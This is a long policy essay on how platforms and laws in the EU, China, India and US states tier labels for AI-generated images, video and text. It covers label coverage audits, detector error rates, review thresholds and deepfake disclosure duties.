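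The standard label still justifies a little reassurance. If the platform had only one label, 22 of the 120 labelled posts, or 18%, would be high-stakes deceptions. Moving 10 of them to a higher tier lowers the share among standard labels to 11%. But a viewer who thinks the platform has found 20 of the 22 would expect only 2 of the remaining 100 standard labels, or 2%, to be on high-stakes deceptions. As with missing labels, the mistake is to overestimate how much the platform catches.

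This account of how people reason is a hypothesis. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find a standard AI label more reassuring when they have also seen a high-risk one.

The closest design is probably that of Chen and colleagues, who showed each participant harmless and high-stakes images with labels of three different lengths. But the length of the label didn't depend on the stakes, so participants had no reason to read a short label as a sign of low risk. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three increasingly severe warnings about a flattering chatbot on 2,610 people. The mildest, a basic AI disclosure, had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot, while the stronger two lowered their trust in it. This shows that a weak label may do little, but not that it reassures people. The experiment compared each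 warning with no warning and didn't present the three as levels of one system.

The hypothesis has some indirect support. People in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments drew conclusions from the absence of a mark, and it seems natural to extend this to the absence of a stronger mark. Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an experiment with Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans, though the researchers presented some as AI-written. This lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The effect of a label evidently depends on what people think the alternatives are.

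However, people can't draw conclusions from a missing High Risk label if they don't know it exists. Meta uses the label sparingly, and the label's text doesn't mention risk or importance, so most users have probably never recognised one. A platform that publicises its strong label helps people understand it, but also teaches them to notice when it is missing. If Meta doesn't publicise its strong label, the standard label is less likely to reassure people, but the strong label may be harder to understand when it appears.

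If tiers differ in prominence and the weaker label is in a menu or an expanded description, most viewers won't see it and will treat the post as unlabelled. When Meta moves the label for AI-edited pictures into the menu, the implied authenticity effect could apply to those pictures directly, even if the label is accurate. This matters much more for pictures like the enlarged blaze near Erbil airport, where editing changed what the picture seemed to show, than for YouTube's cartoons, which nobody mistakes for camera footage.

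In five focus groups with 18 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found little enthusiasm for labelling by importance. A few participants liked the idea at first, and one wanted labels on images of politicians and global events but saw no need for them on pictures of dogs, pies or cars. But they struggled to say what would count as contentious, and most ended up wanting labels on every AI image. Partly for this reason, the researchers advise platforms not to use different labels for different kinds of AI images. This is useful evidence about what people find simple and fair, but the preferences of 18 people can't show which system would deceive fewer viewers.

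### Marking what is real

The most obvious remedy is to mark verified content as well as suspect content, which worked for headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing marks such as "Human-made" or "Verified" on images. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice in a video's description when C2PA metadata confirms it.

Pennycook and colleagues, though, stamped the same share of true and false headlines in their experiment, so a missing stamp gave no clue to whether a headline was true. A platform would find that hard to copy. In the example of 1,000 posts, it labels 40% of the AI-made ones, so it would also have to verify 40% of the 700 real ones, or 280. That would leave 600 unmarked posts, of which 180, or 30%, would be AI-made, the same share as among all 1,000. If the platform could verify only 35 real posts, about 21% of unmarked posts would be AI-made, barely different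 from the 20% without verification marks. Seeing a few marks might still remind people that an unmarked post is unverified, but nobody has tested that for images.

Very high coverage would create the opposite problem. If the platform verified 560 of the 700 real posts, 56% of the unmarked posts would be AI-made, and viewers would have good reason to doubt the 140 real ones among them. Those might include footage from a witness whose old phone doesn't attach Content Credentials. In the headline experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps similarly made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

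"Human-made" marks can also be abused. Participants in LeeYouk's early interviews worried that the category was ambiguous and that creators would use it strategically. Even an accurate mark can mislead people: "Captured with a camera" would be true of the photo of Jakarta with the Manila caption, but it could make the false caption more convincing. This is a serious concern because participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study became more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images even without such a mark. A camera mark should therefore include a note that it doesn't cover the caption, though it is unclear how many people would read the note.

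### Showing what nobody has checked

A platform could instead counter the mistaken inference by showing a status such as "Not reviewed". This would be accurate and need no new detection technology, but in the example it would appear on all 880 unlabelled posts, including hundreds of ordinary photographs. It might make people suspicious of everything at first, and they would soon stop noticing it.

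It seems more practical to put the status only on posts with the standard label, which would mean 110 posts instead of 880. The notice could read "Made with AI. Nobody has checked whether this is misleading," which is close to Lin and Zhang's suggested disclaimer. It addresses the worry that people will take the standard label to mean a post isn't misleading. The extra sentence might also lower belief in accurate posts illustrated with AI, as plain labels already seem to do, so a platform should test it on true and false posts before adopting it. It would not help with the 28 high-stakes deceptions that have no label.

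### Saying how much gets a label

Another option is to tell people how complete the labelling is. In the example, a viewer who knows that the platform catches 40% of AI posts can work out that the risk is closer to 20% than to 4%, or at least see that a missing label doesn't mean much.

At first sight, research on headlines suggests that explaining a labelling policy won't stop people from assuming that unlabelled content has been checked. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that unchecked headlines would have no stamp. Many participants still thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore say that the implied truth effect persists even when the labelling policy is explained.

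But that explanation gave participants good reason to trust the unstamped headlines. Those who saw only "FALSE" stamps had 16 true and 4 false headlines without one. If fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the true headlines, then 12 of the 20 unstamped ones had passed a check. Telling people that a platform misses most AI posts would instead give them reason to doubt the unlabeled ones. Pennycook and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. Their experiment is weak evidence against announcing low coverage, because they told participants that coverage was high.

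Finding an accurate figure for label coverage is harder, because a platform can count the AI posts it labelled but has to estimate how many it missed. A single average can also mislead, because coverage may be lowest for the posts that matter most. LeeYouk reports that Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit found labels on 61% of test uploads with provenance signals but on only 33% of deepfakes that experts had identified. A platform that advertised the first figure would encourage people to trust unlabelled deepfakes. It would do better to publish the rate for deceptive content separately and to put a short notice, such as "Many AI posts have no label", where people see the labels.

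## How tier decisions are made at scale and where they go wrong

In June 2025, the fake Haifa video went without Meta's High Risk AI label because it never reached anyone who could have applied one. Most posts get their tier by default in this way. Staff can't look at every upload, so a post stays in the lowest tier unless something moves it up: the uploader's own statement, a record in the file, a detector, a user report, a fact-checker's rating or a reviewer's decision. Each of these can miss a dangerous fake, and most can also lead to a label on an honest post.

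### What uploaders disclose

A platform's first chance to label a post comes at upload, when it asks whether the uploader used AI. The people who answer truthfully are mostly people with nothing to hide. Suppose 100 people each upload one realistic AI video, and 10 of them want to deceive their viewers. If 70% of the other 90 disclose their AI use and none of the deceivers do, the platform labels 63 of the 100 videos but none of the deceptive ones, which then make up 27% of the unlabelled videos.

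Real posts show signs of the same selection. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for risk-related words, such as "war" and "storm", and AI-related ones, such as "madewithai". On Instagram and TikTok, where they could tell who had applied a label, creators had applied about 40% of the labels. But the researchers also examined 500 of the posts by hand to find deepfakes (fakes that a viewer could take for real). Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related searches, only one had an AI keyword from its creator in the caption.

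Penalties could give people who want to keep their accounts a reason to disclose AI content. For users who repeatedly fail to disclose it, YouTube may label their videos itself, remove content or suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme. Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalised only repeated failures that had reached its policy staff, though it has since begun to limit the reach of undisclosed AI content more widely. Penalties would matter to the page behind the Haifa video, which could earn money from Facebook, but not to someone who opens a new account to post a single fake.

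Self-disclosure can also produce labels that shouldn't be there. A cautious uploader may tick the box for a colour correction, which does little harm. Someone could do more harm by reposting genuine footage of police violence and declaring it AI-made to discredit it.

### How metadata gets lost

A record in the file helps only if it is still there when the platform reads the file. Screenshots and screen recordings usually don't preserve it. Platforms can also miss an intact record, because AI companies write it in different places and platforms don't check all of them.

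In March 2026 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, described a mismatch between how AI companies mark images and which marks platforms read. Meta AI marked its images in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read only the first kind and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both, but recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials and not Google's more complex version. So an image from Meta AI could get a label on Instagram and none on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube, even if nobody had tampered with it.

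Platforms also remove records. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to several platforms in 2025, none of them kept its Content Credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts in September 2026 and found most of the original signals gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Fakes spread between platforms, and each platform that strips the record leaves the next without it. The Haifa video, for example, seems to have started on TikTok before it appeared on Facebook, Instagram and X.

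Metadata can also cause ordinary photographs to be labeled as AI-generated, as happened when retouching tools triggered Meta's old "Made with AI" label. It can make a fake look authentic too. If someone points a camera with Content Credentials at a screen showing an AI video, the resulting recording may qualify for the "Captured with a camera" notice. YouTube calls this weakness "air-gapping".

### How much AI content gets a label

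The first large test of these systems came from Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators. The Oversight Board cited this audit in the Haifa case when it criticised Meta for labelling the output of its own AI tools inconsistently.

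Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 17 files from ten AI tools. Each file showed a person walking down a street, and the researchers checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
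|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the files came from different tools and the second test was tiny, but Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss. Instagram labelled files from Google and OpenAI, so Meta has probably started reading Content Credentials. Some of those files were videos, which Meta couldn't label automatically when it answered the Board's questions about Haifa. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although their Content Credentials were intact and TikTok says it uses them as one of its signals.

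All of these tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. Coverage of posts already in circulation is lower. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain in June 2025. About half of the AI content it found on TikTok had a disclosure, and some creators had buried theirs in a long list of hashtags. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but it was based on only 13 posts.

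Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes through risk-related searches, and 14 of them had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The sample may also overstate how often deepfakes are labeled. The researchers counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, and people who make fakes that carefully are likely to remove the metadata too. Across all the deepfakes in the sample with view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

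These figures describe the lower tier. The researchers' list of Instagram labels includes "AI info", a "Likely made with AI" line in the description and an "AI creator" label for accounts. Neither of Meta's High Risk labels is on the list, even though the researchers' search words included "war", "iran" and "trump".

### Detectors, and YouTube's in particular

If nobody discloses AI use and the file has no record of it, a platform can still examine the picture. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) tested commercial and free detectors and found them better at recognising real images than fake ones. Most of the detectors missed AI edits to real photographs, including those in a picture the White House had posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

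A detector that rarely flags real footage can still produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose people post a million videos about a war, 1,000 of them dangerous fakes, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the other videos. It would flag 900 fakes and 9,990 other videos, so only about 8% of the flagged videos would be dangerous fakes. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a reviewer over 900 hours. Even a perfect detector of AI use wouldn't solve this, because it would also flag harmless AI-generated videos, such as animated maps and illustrated prayers.

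Since May 2026, YouTube has let its software apply the AI label first and the uploader object afterwards. The uploader gets a notification in YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their videos, and can usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. 9to5Google noted that YouTube gave little detail on whether anyone reviews that answer.

Uploaders still can't remove labels based on YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review, though YouTube's announcement limits the metadata exception to cases where the metadata shows that AI made the whole video. Before the change, uploaders couldn't remove any label YouTube added to undisclosed content.

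The new arrangement makes sense for honest people. If the detector mistakes a real surfer for a synthetic one, the person who filmed her can correct the label in a minute. But a deceiver can remove an accurate label just as easily. The announcement mentions automatic labels only for uploaders who don't answer, so it is unclear what happens when someone answers "No" from the start. YouTube's remaining protection is manual review, and the company may penalise people who keep hiding their AI use, but a fake video about a missile strike can do its harm within a day.

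Some evidence suggests that YouTube's detector works. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026, though more AI uploads or more disclosure could also explain the rise. In their upload test, YouTube labelled a video from the AI company Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. But it did not label videos from OpenAI and Grok, though both had intact Content Credentials.

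### Reports, fact-checkers and reviewers

Software can estimate whether AI made a video, but someone still has to judge whether it will deceive people about something important. User reports can bring a post to that person's attention, but people who believe a fake don't report it as fake. The user who appealed over the Haifa video, for example, seems to have thought it was real. Platforms also can't label every post that users report, because organised groups could then get genuine footage they dislike labelled by reporting it.

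Meta also looks for posts that may go viral. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it tends to delay review until many people have seen the post, and it misses posts that spread too slowly, like the unlabelled copy of the Kurdish recording.

Fact-checkers can't keep up either. Some of Meta's systems show a post to fewer people while it waits for a fact-check, but others only add it to the queue. In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. Indicator reported in September 2026 that these notes covered 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

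Meta's policy staff handle the last step in applying a High Risk label, and they need evidence that the content isn't real. After the Kurdish case, the Oversight Board urged Meta to consider building the technical expertise itself instead of relying on outsiders. In the Haifa decision, the Board said that many of Meta's partner organisations find the company less responsive than before, partly because it has cut its own teams. Better public detection tools would help. Since August 2026, California and the EU have required companies with AI generators to offer ways to detect their output. But when Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 companies that month, seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one company's detector recognised all of its own AI images.

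Human reviewers rarely label a post wrongly, but they miss many that need labels because so few posts reach them. The Oversight Board therefore asked Meta to build clearer routes from its automated systems to its policy staff and to apply High Risk labels much more often. Meta's crisis protocol was active during the Israel-Iran war, but it hadn't changed the automated systems.

### The dilemma of copies

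Once reviewers decide that a recording is fake, software can find other copies by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the sound or picture. The platform then has to decide which copies get the label.

If a platform labels every copy of a fake clip, it also labels the post of a journalist who shares the clip to show how it was faked. If it waits for a person to read each caption, identical fakes stay up without a label, as one copy of the Kurdish recording did. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, of which 900 present the clip as real and 100 debunk it. Labelling them all puts a needless warning on 100 posts. A team that can review only 50 copies before the election leaves at least 850 deceptive ones unlabelled.

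As a compromise, Meta labels identical copies except those that people clearly share to condemn or debunk the content. Its reply to the Oversight Board gives the example of a caption stating that the video is AI-generated and false. This is better than reviewing copies one by one, but a person or system still has to understand the captions, including sarcastic ones in languages for which Meta has few reviewers. Someone trying to deceive people could also avoid the label by adding "this is fake" at the end of a long caption that few people will open.

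A more precise label would make the choice easier. "This content may have been digitally created" could suggest that the journalist's whole report is fake. "The recording in this post may have been digitally created" is accurate on both the fake and the debunking, and it supports the journalist's point. A platform that labels every copy, regardless of caption, would then do less damage.

Altered copies are harder to label because Meta passes a fact-checker's rating on to identical and nearly identical posts, but interprets "nearly identical" narrowly. The Oversight Board thought the text added to the Haifa video might explain why Meta didn't apply AFP's finding about a very similar video to it. The Board also considered the Duterte video nearly identical to content that fact-checkers had already rated. Looser matching would catch more of these versions, but it could also label genuine footage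 of the same street or protest.

### How sure a platform should be

The platform is uncertain at every step, so it must decide how much doubt to accept. In a simple model, let *B* be the harm that a label prevents on a deceptive post, *C* the harm done by wrongly labelling an honest one, and *p* the probability that the post is deceptive. The expected benefit of a label is *pB* and its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*, so the benefit is larger when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

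If *B* is three times *C*, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The platform should then label some posts that are probably honest, because a missed fake does three times as much damage as a mistaken label. With the same values, labelling all copies of a fake is better than labelling none if more than a quarter of them present it as real. But the flagged war videos in the earlier example had only an 8% chance of being dangerous fakes, so a detector's flag alone wouldn't justify the strong label.

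Higher stakes lower the threshold, which would be 10% if *B* were nine times *C*. Meta's rule doesn't adjust for stakes in this way, since it requires reliable signs of digital alteration however much is at stake.

Delay raises the threshold for labelling even as evidence accumulates. If 80% of a post's views come before the label, the label can help only the remaining 20% of viewers, so *B* falls from 3*C* to 0.6*C* and the threshold rises to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. Suppose that an hour after upload the platform thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is deceptive, and that a day later, after 80% of the views, a forensic specialist raises this to 60%. The platform should have labelled the video at the first estimate, because the second, though higher, is below the new threshold.

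This result assumes that *C* stays the same, which is debatable. An honest post has also had most of its views by then, so a mistaken label would mislead fewer people about it. If *C* shrank in proportion to *B*, the threshold would stay at 25%. *C* probably shrinks, but by a smaller proportion than *B*, because even a late accusation hurts the poster's reputation. If half of *C* is fixed and the other half shrinks with the remaining views, the threshold is 50%.

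In any version, delay is a reason to withhold a label only when there is still real doubt about whether AI made the content. Even if 99% of the views had already happened and *C* hadn't shrunk at all, the threshold would be about 97%. By the time Meta's staff had examined the Haifa video, they had already spent the time on the review, and there was little doubt that AI had made it. A label would have done only a little good by then, but it would have carried hardly any risk of wronging an honest poster.

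### Labelling first and checking later

A platform could avoid the delay by using a provisional label, such as "We are checking whether this video is real". This label accuses nobody, so it does less harm when applied by mistake. Suppose it prevents half as much harm as the full label and does a fifth as much harm when it is wrong. If *B* was originally 3*C*, the threshold becomes 0.2/(1.5 + 0.2), or about 12%. The platform could apply the label within the first hour, before most viewers have seen the video, and replace or remove it after a review.

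Platforms already take similar provisional steps. Meta temporarily demoted the Duterte video, for example, although viewers couldn't see that it had. YouTube's detector label is also provisional, but the uploader, rather than a reviewer, can settle the question.

The harm falls mainly on real footage. Just above a threshold of 12%, about seven in eight posts with the notice are honest, and during a war the honest ones would include videos of real air strikes. If reviewers clear such a video after a day, when it has already had 80% of its views, most of its audience will have seen the notice and will never see the correction. A government could also try to discredit the footage by organising a wave of reports to trigger the notice.

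A provisional label also needs an end date. The fact-checkers never reached the Haifa video, so a provisional label on it might have stayed for months and become a permanent, unconfirmed accusation. If the label expired automatically after 24 hours, a deceiver would only have to wait for it to disappear. A platform that uses provisional labels therefore has to limit them to the number of posts its reviewers can clear in time, and it could notify people who saw the label of the result.

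## Tiers written into law

Meta decides post by post whether something deserves a strong label, often too late. A law can specify in advance which kinds of content need a label and who must add it, so nobody has to estimate how far a post will spread. But legislators have to choose the categories before they see the posts, and their choices have varied widely.

### The EU's duty to label deepfakes

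Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. For example, the maker of an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that uses the generator for a poster is a deployer. Providers must put machine-readable marks in whatever their systems generate, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers must tell people, in a way they can see or hear, that certain content is AI-generated.

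A deployer must label every deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, video or audio recording that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or true.

The European Commission interprets this definition broadly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. "Existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented street counts but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Deployers also have to consider the children, older people and others they can expect in their audience, so content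 that would fool only some of those people may still be a deepfake.

Small edits usually fall outside the definition. The Commission's examples include colour correction and removing a passer-by, but it warns that substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may count. The test is how the edit affects people's view of what is authentic or true, not how much of the picture AI produced. This test suits the enlarged blaze near Erbil airport better than Meta's distinction between generated and edited images does.

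The definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on how important the content is. A travel company's photorealistic AI picture of a resort beach that doesn't exist needs a label, just as a fake video of a bombed city does. The talking beetroot that tells viewers to stop taking their pills probably doesn't need one, because the Commission's list of things that aren't deepfakes includes a video of mice arguing about cheese.

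### Less intrusive labels for art and satire

The Act has a lower tier for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer still has to disclose them, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The disclosure could go in a film's credits or on a gallery's entrance ticket.

The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. A clip needs the full label if its audience might not recognise it as satire, and if a work both informs and entertains, the Commission treats it as informative. The comedy account's video of a finance minister announcing an umbrella tax would probably qualify for the lighter treatment because the joke is obvious.

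Suppose someone then reposts the clip on a fake news page. The clip's creator doesn't have to plan for redistribution beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. The reposter may never have used an AI system. If so, Article 50 gives them no duty, and nobody has to give the clip a stronger label in its new setting.

The EU requires a clear label on every professional deepfake and allows a weaker one for art, but neither the Act nor the guidelines provide for a stronger one. Meta instead uses a weak label by default and a stronger one for a few dangerous posts.

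### AI text on matters of public interest

Importance does matter in the rule on text, which requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on "matters of public interest", a phrase much like the one in Meta's policy. Unlike Meta, the Commission lists what the phrase covers: politics, public administration, justice, fundamental rights, public security, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may reasonably debate. The matter can be local, so an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision counts.

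This list makes the rule easier to apply, but it excludes little non-fiction. Most of the Commission's examples of text outside the rule are excluded for other reasons. A fantasy novel is excluded because it doesn't inform anyone about public affairs, and a news summary that a chatbot shows to a single user is excluded because it isn't published. Meta uses public importance to select a few posts, while the EU uses it to leave out text such as product descriptions.

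The larger exclusion is for text that people have checked. A publisher needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the Commission:

- the reviewer must examine the substance, which includes checking facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough;
- another AI system can't do the review;
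- if AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies;
- the publisher should make the responsible person's or organisation's contact details easy to find.

This exception covers only text. A newspaper whose editors have approved a deepfake still has to label it.

The exception also depends on how someone checked the article, so it doesn't track accuracy very closely. An accurate storm warning needs a label if a weather institute's AI system posts it without review, while an article full of errors needs none if a qualified editor reviewed it in earnest and got the facts wrong. Wang and colleagues found that an AI label made a policy article seem slightly less accurate, so a label might do the same to the storm warning. The institute can avoid the label by having an official approve the warning first, which takes time but is probably a good idea anyway.

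### Who has to add the label

The duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides whether and how to use the AI system. If a company orders an advertisement and leaves all decisions about AI to its agency, the agency is the deployer. The agency's designers aren't separate deployers, because they work under its control.

People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity have no duty to label. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. The exemption seems sensible for someone who sends friends an AI beach picture, but it also covers a private citizen who publicly posts a fake video they made of a candidate. It no longer applies if the activity regularly earns the person money.

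The page that posted the Haifa video could earn money from Facebook, so its activity may well have been professional. Being outside the EU wouldn't have exempted it, since the duty extends to foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will see their content. But the video seems to have started on TikTok. If the page only copied it, the page wasn't the deployer and would have had no duty to disclose anything, even under today's rules.

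Where Article 50 applies to deployers, it makes self-disclosure a legal obligation. The fine for breaking it can reach €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure is the limit, so an outlet with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Anyone may complain to the authorities.

Fines should make advertisers and publishers careful, but they are much less likely to worry an anonymous operator abroad. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability but argues that they can't by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies, including foreign interference.

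### The Code of Practice

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that shows how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary and, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, Reed Smith reports. The authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough.

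The Code offers three free icons built around the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for other text. In the Commission's user tests, icons with an explicit word were clearer and easier to notice than those without one. Deployers can design their own label instead, but "AI" must be its main visual element.

The placement rules are stricter than what many platforms do. People must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking anything. It should be on the content or appear to be, for instance in the top right corner of a picture. In a video, the label appears at the beginning, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late and share short extracts. A sound recording opens with a spoken notice. In an article, the label can go near the headline.

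The Code uses "public interest" only to identify the text that needs a label, and it has no special icon for health or elections. Signatories must consider whether the context is sensitive, as in finance or medicine, when they apply the design rules, and they may vary the icon's size and style. A hospital might reasonably choose a larger icon for a video about heart attacks than a shop would for a video about sofas. The Code doesn't specify how much larger, so this is a weak kind of tier. The Code also makes clear that its labels show where content came from, not whether to trust it, so they are process-based at every level of importance.

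The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of those four signed the section for deployers, which covers visible labels. Its 219 signatories include advertising agencies, news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. The four companies' absence leaves less of a gap than it seems, because the section for deployers would commit Meta to labelling only the deepfakes it makes itself, not those its users post.

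The duty to label deepfakes and text began on 2 August 2026 with no grace period. But an amending law that took effect on 27 July gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The rules for older material are inconsistent. A deepfake generated before 2 August needs no label, but an article written by AI before that date needs one if it is first published afterwards. A company could apparently use a deepfake from July in its autumn advertising without a label, although the Commission encourages companies to add one.

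### Where platforms come in

A platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. They become deployers only when they use AI themselves, for example in their own marketing.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, fills part of the gap. It requires the largest platforms to reduce the serious risks their services create for society. The measures it lists as options include "prominent markings" on fake images, audio and video that people could mistake for real. This covers fakes made with any tool, so it could apply to the Serbian protest footage with the added pro-Duterte chants, which Article 50 doesn't cover if nobody used AI to make it. But a platform can argue that it reduces the risk in some other way.

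The Code links the two laws by encouraging platforms to offer the EU icon, or an equivalent, when people upload content. Deployers can rely on a platform's tool if the resulting label is clear enough. The Commission writes that information hidden under layers of menu options isn't clear, and Meta puts the "AI info" label for AI-edited content in the post's menu. If a business posted an edited picture that amounts to a deepfake and relied on that label alone, it would probably be breaking the law, but Meta would not be breaking Article 50.

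The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) doubts that offering the icon would protect a platform against enforcement over deepfakes. It also raises a harder case, in which someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely. It isn't clear who would be liable, because the provider marked the file properly, the platform received it without marks, and the person who removed them may be impossible to find.

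### China's labels for AI content in general

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply the same rules to important and trivial subjects, so an AI-generated picture of a beach at sunset needs a label just as one of a bombed city does. AI services must put hidden marks in the files they generate and visible or audible labels on most content that could confuse the public, including text, speech, images and video. Under the accompanying technical standard, the height of the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a phone video 1,080 pixels wide.

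Platforms must also label AI-generated content, in tiers based on the strength of the evidence rather than on what is at stake. If a file's metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only found other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

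China requires users who post AI content to declare it, and bans anyone from maliciously removing or forging a label. Because the rules cover everyone from the generator to the uploader, a fake can be labeled at several points. But people also see labels constantly, which makes China's approach the most vulnerable to banner blindness.

### India's abandoned minimum size

India's government proposed in October 2025 that labels should cover at least 10% of the area of a picture or video, or the first 10% of a sound recording. On a phone video measuring 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a label across the full width would have been at least 192 pixels high. On a ten-minute recording, the label would have taken up the first minute.

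The final rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, dropped the minimum percentage and require a label that is prominent and easy to notice. They cover realistic audio and visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They don't cover text, and they exempt routine editing in good faith. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label content they confirm is synthetic.

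India also has a tier above labelling. Services that let people make synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to block some kinds of it, including content that deceptively misrepresents what a real person said or did. A fake of a candidate could therefore be prohibited instead of labelled, depending on whether it is likely to deceive.

India's Election Commission did adopt the 10% figure in October 2025, when it told parties and candidates to put a label of at least that size on their AI-made campaign material. Of all these rules, this one is the closest to a high-stakes label in Meta's sense, because it applies to a fixed subject and makes the label measurably more prominent.

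### Election deepfakes in US states

More than two dozen US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Many define a tier by subject and date, covering only content about a candidate or an election that appears within a set number of days before the vote.

Texas passed one of the earliest election deepfake laws in 2019. The law made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Arizona's 2024 law applies within 90 days of an election and allows a deceptive deepfake of a candidate if it carries a clear disclosure. Florida requires a notice on certain political advertisements made with generative AI, regardless of how close the election is.

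California went further in 2024 with two laws. AB 2839 restricted materially deceptive election content from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. It allowed parody only with a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other such content.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged these laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839, noting that a label of the required size would fill the screen on a video like Kohls's. In August 2025, he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. He also ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from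 liability for what their users post.

The argument against compulsory labels starts from the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. A required notice makes a satirist add a sentence they didn't choose, and "this is a parody" can ruin a joke. A law that applies only to speech about elections also singles out speech by its content, so courts ask whether it serves a compelling public interest and whether a less restrictive measure would do.

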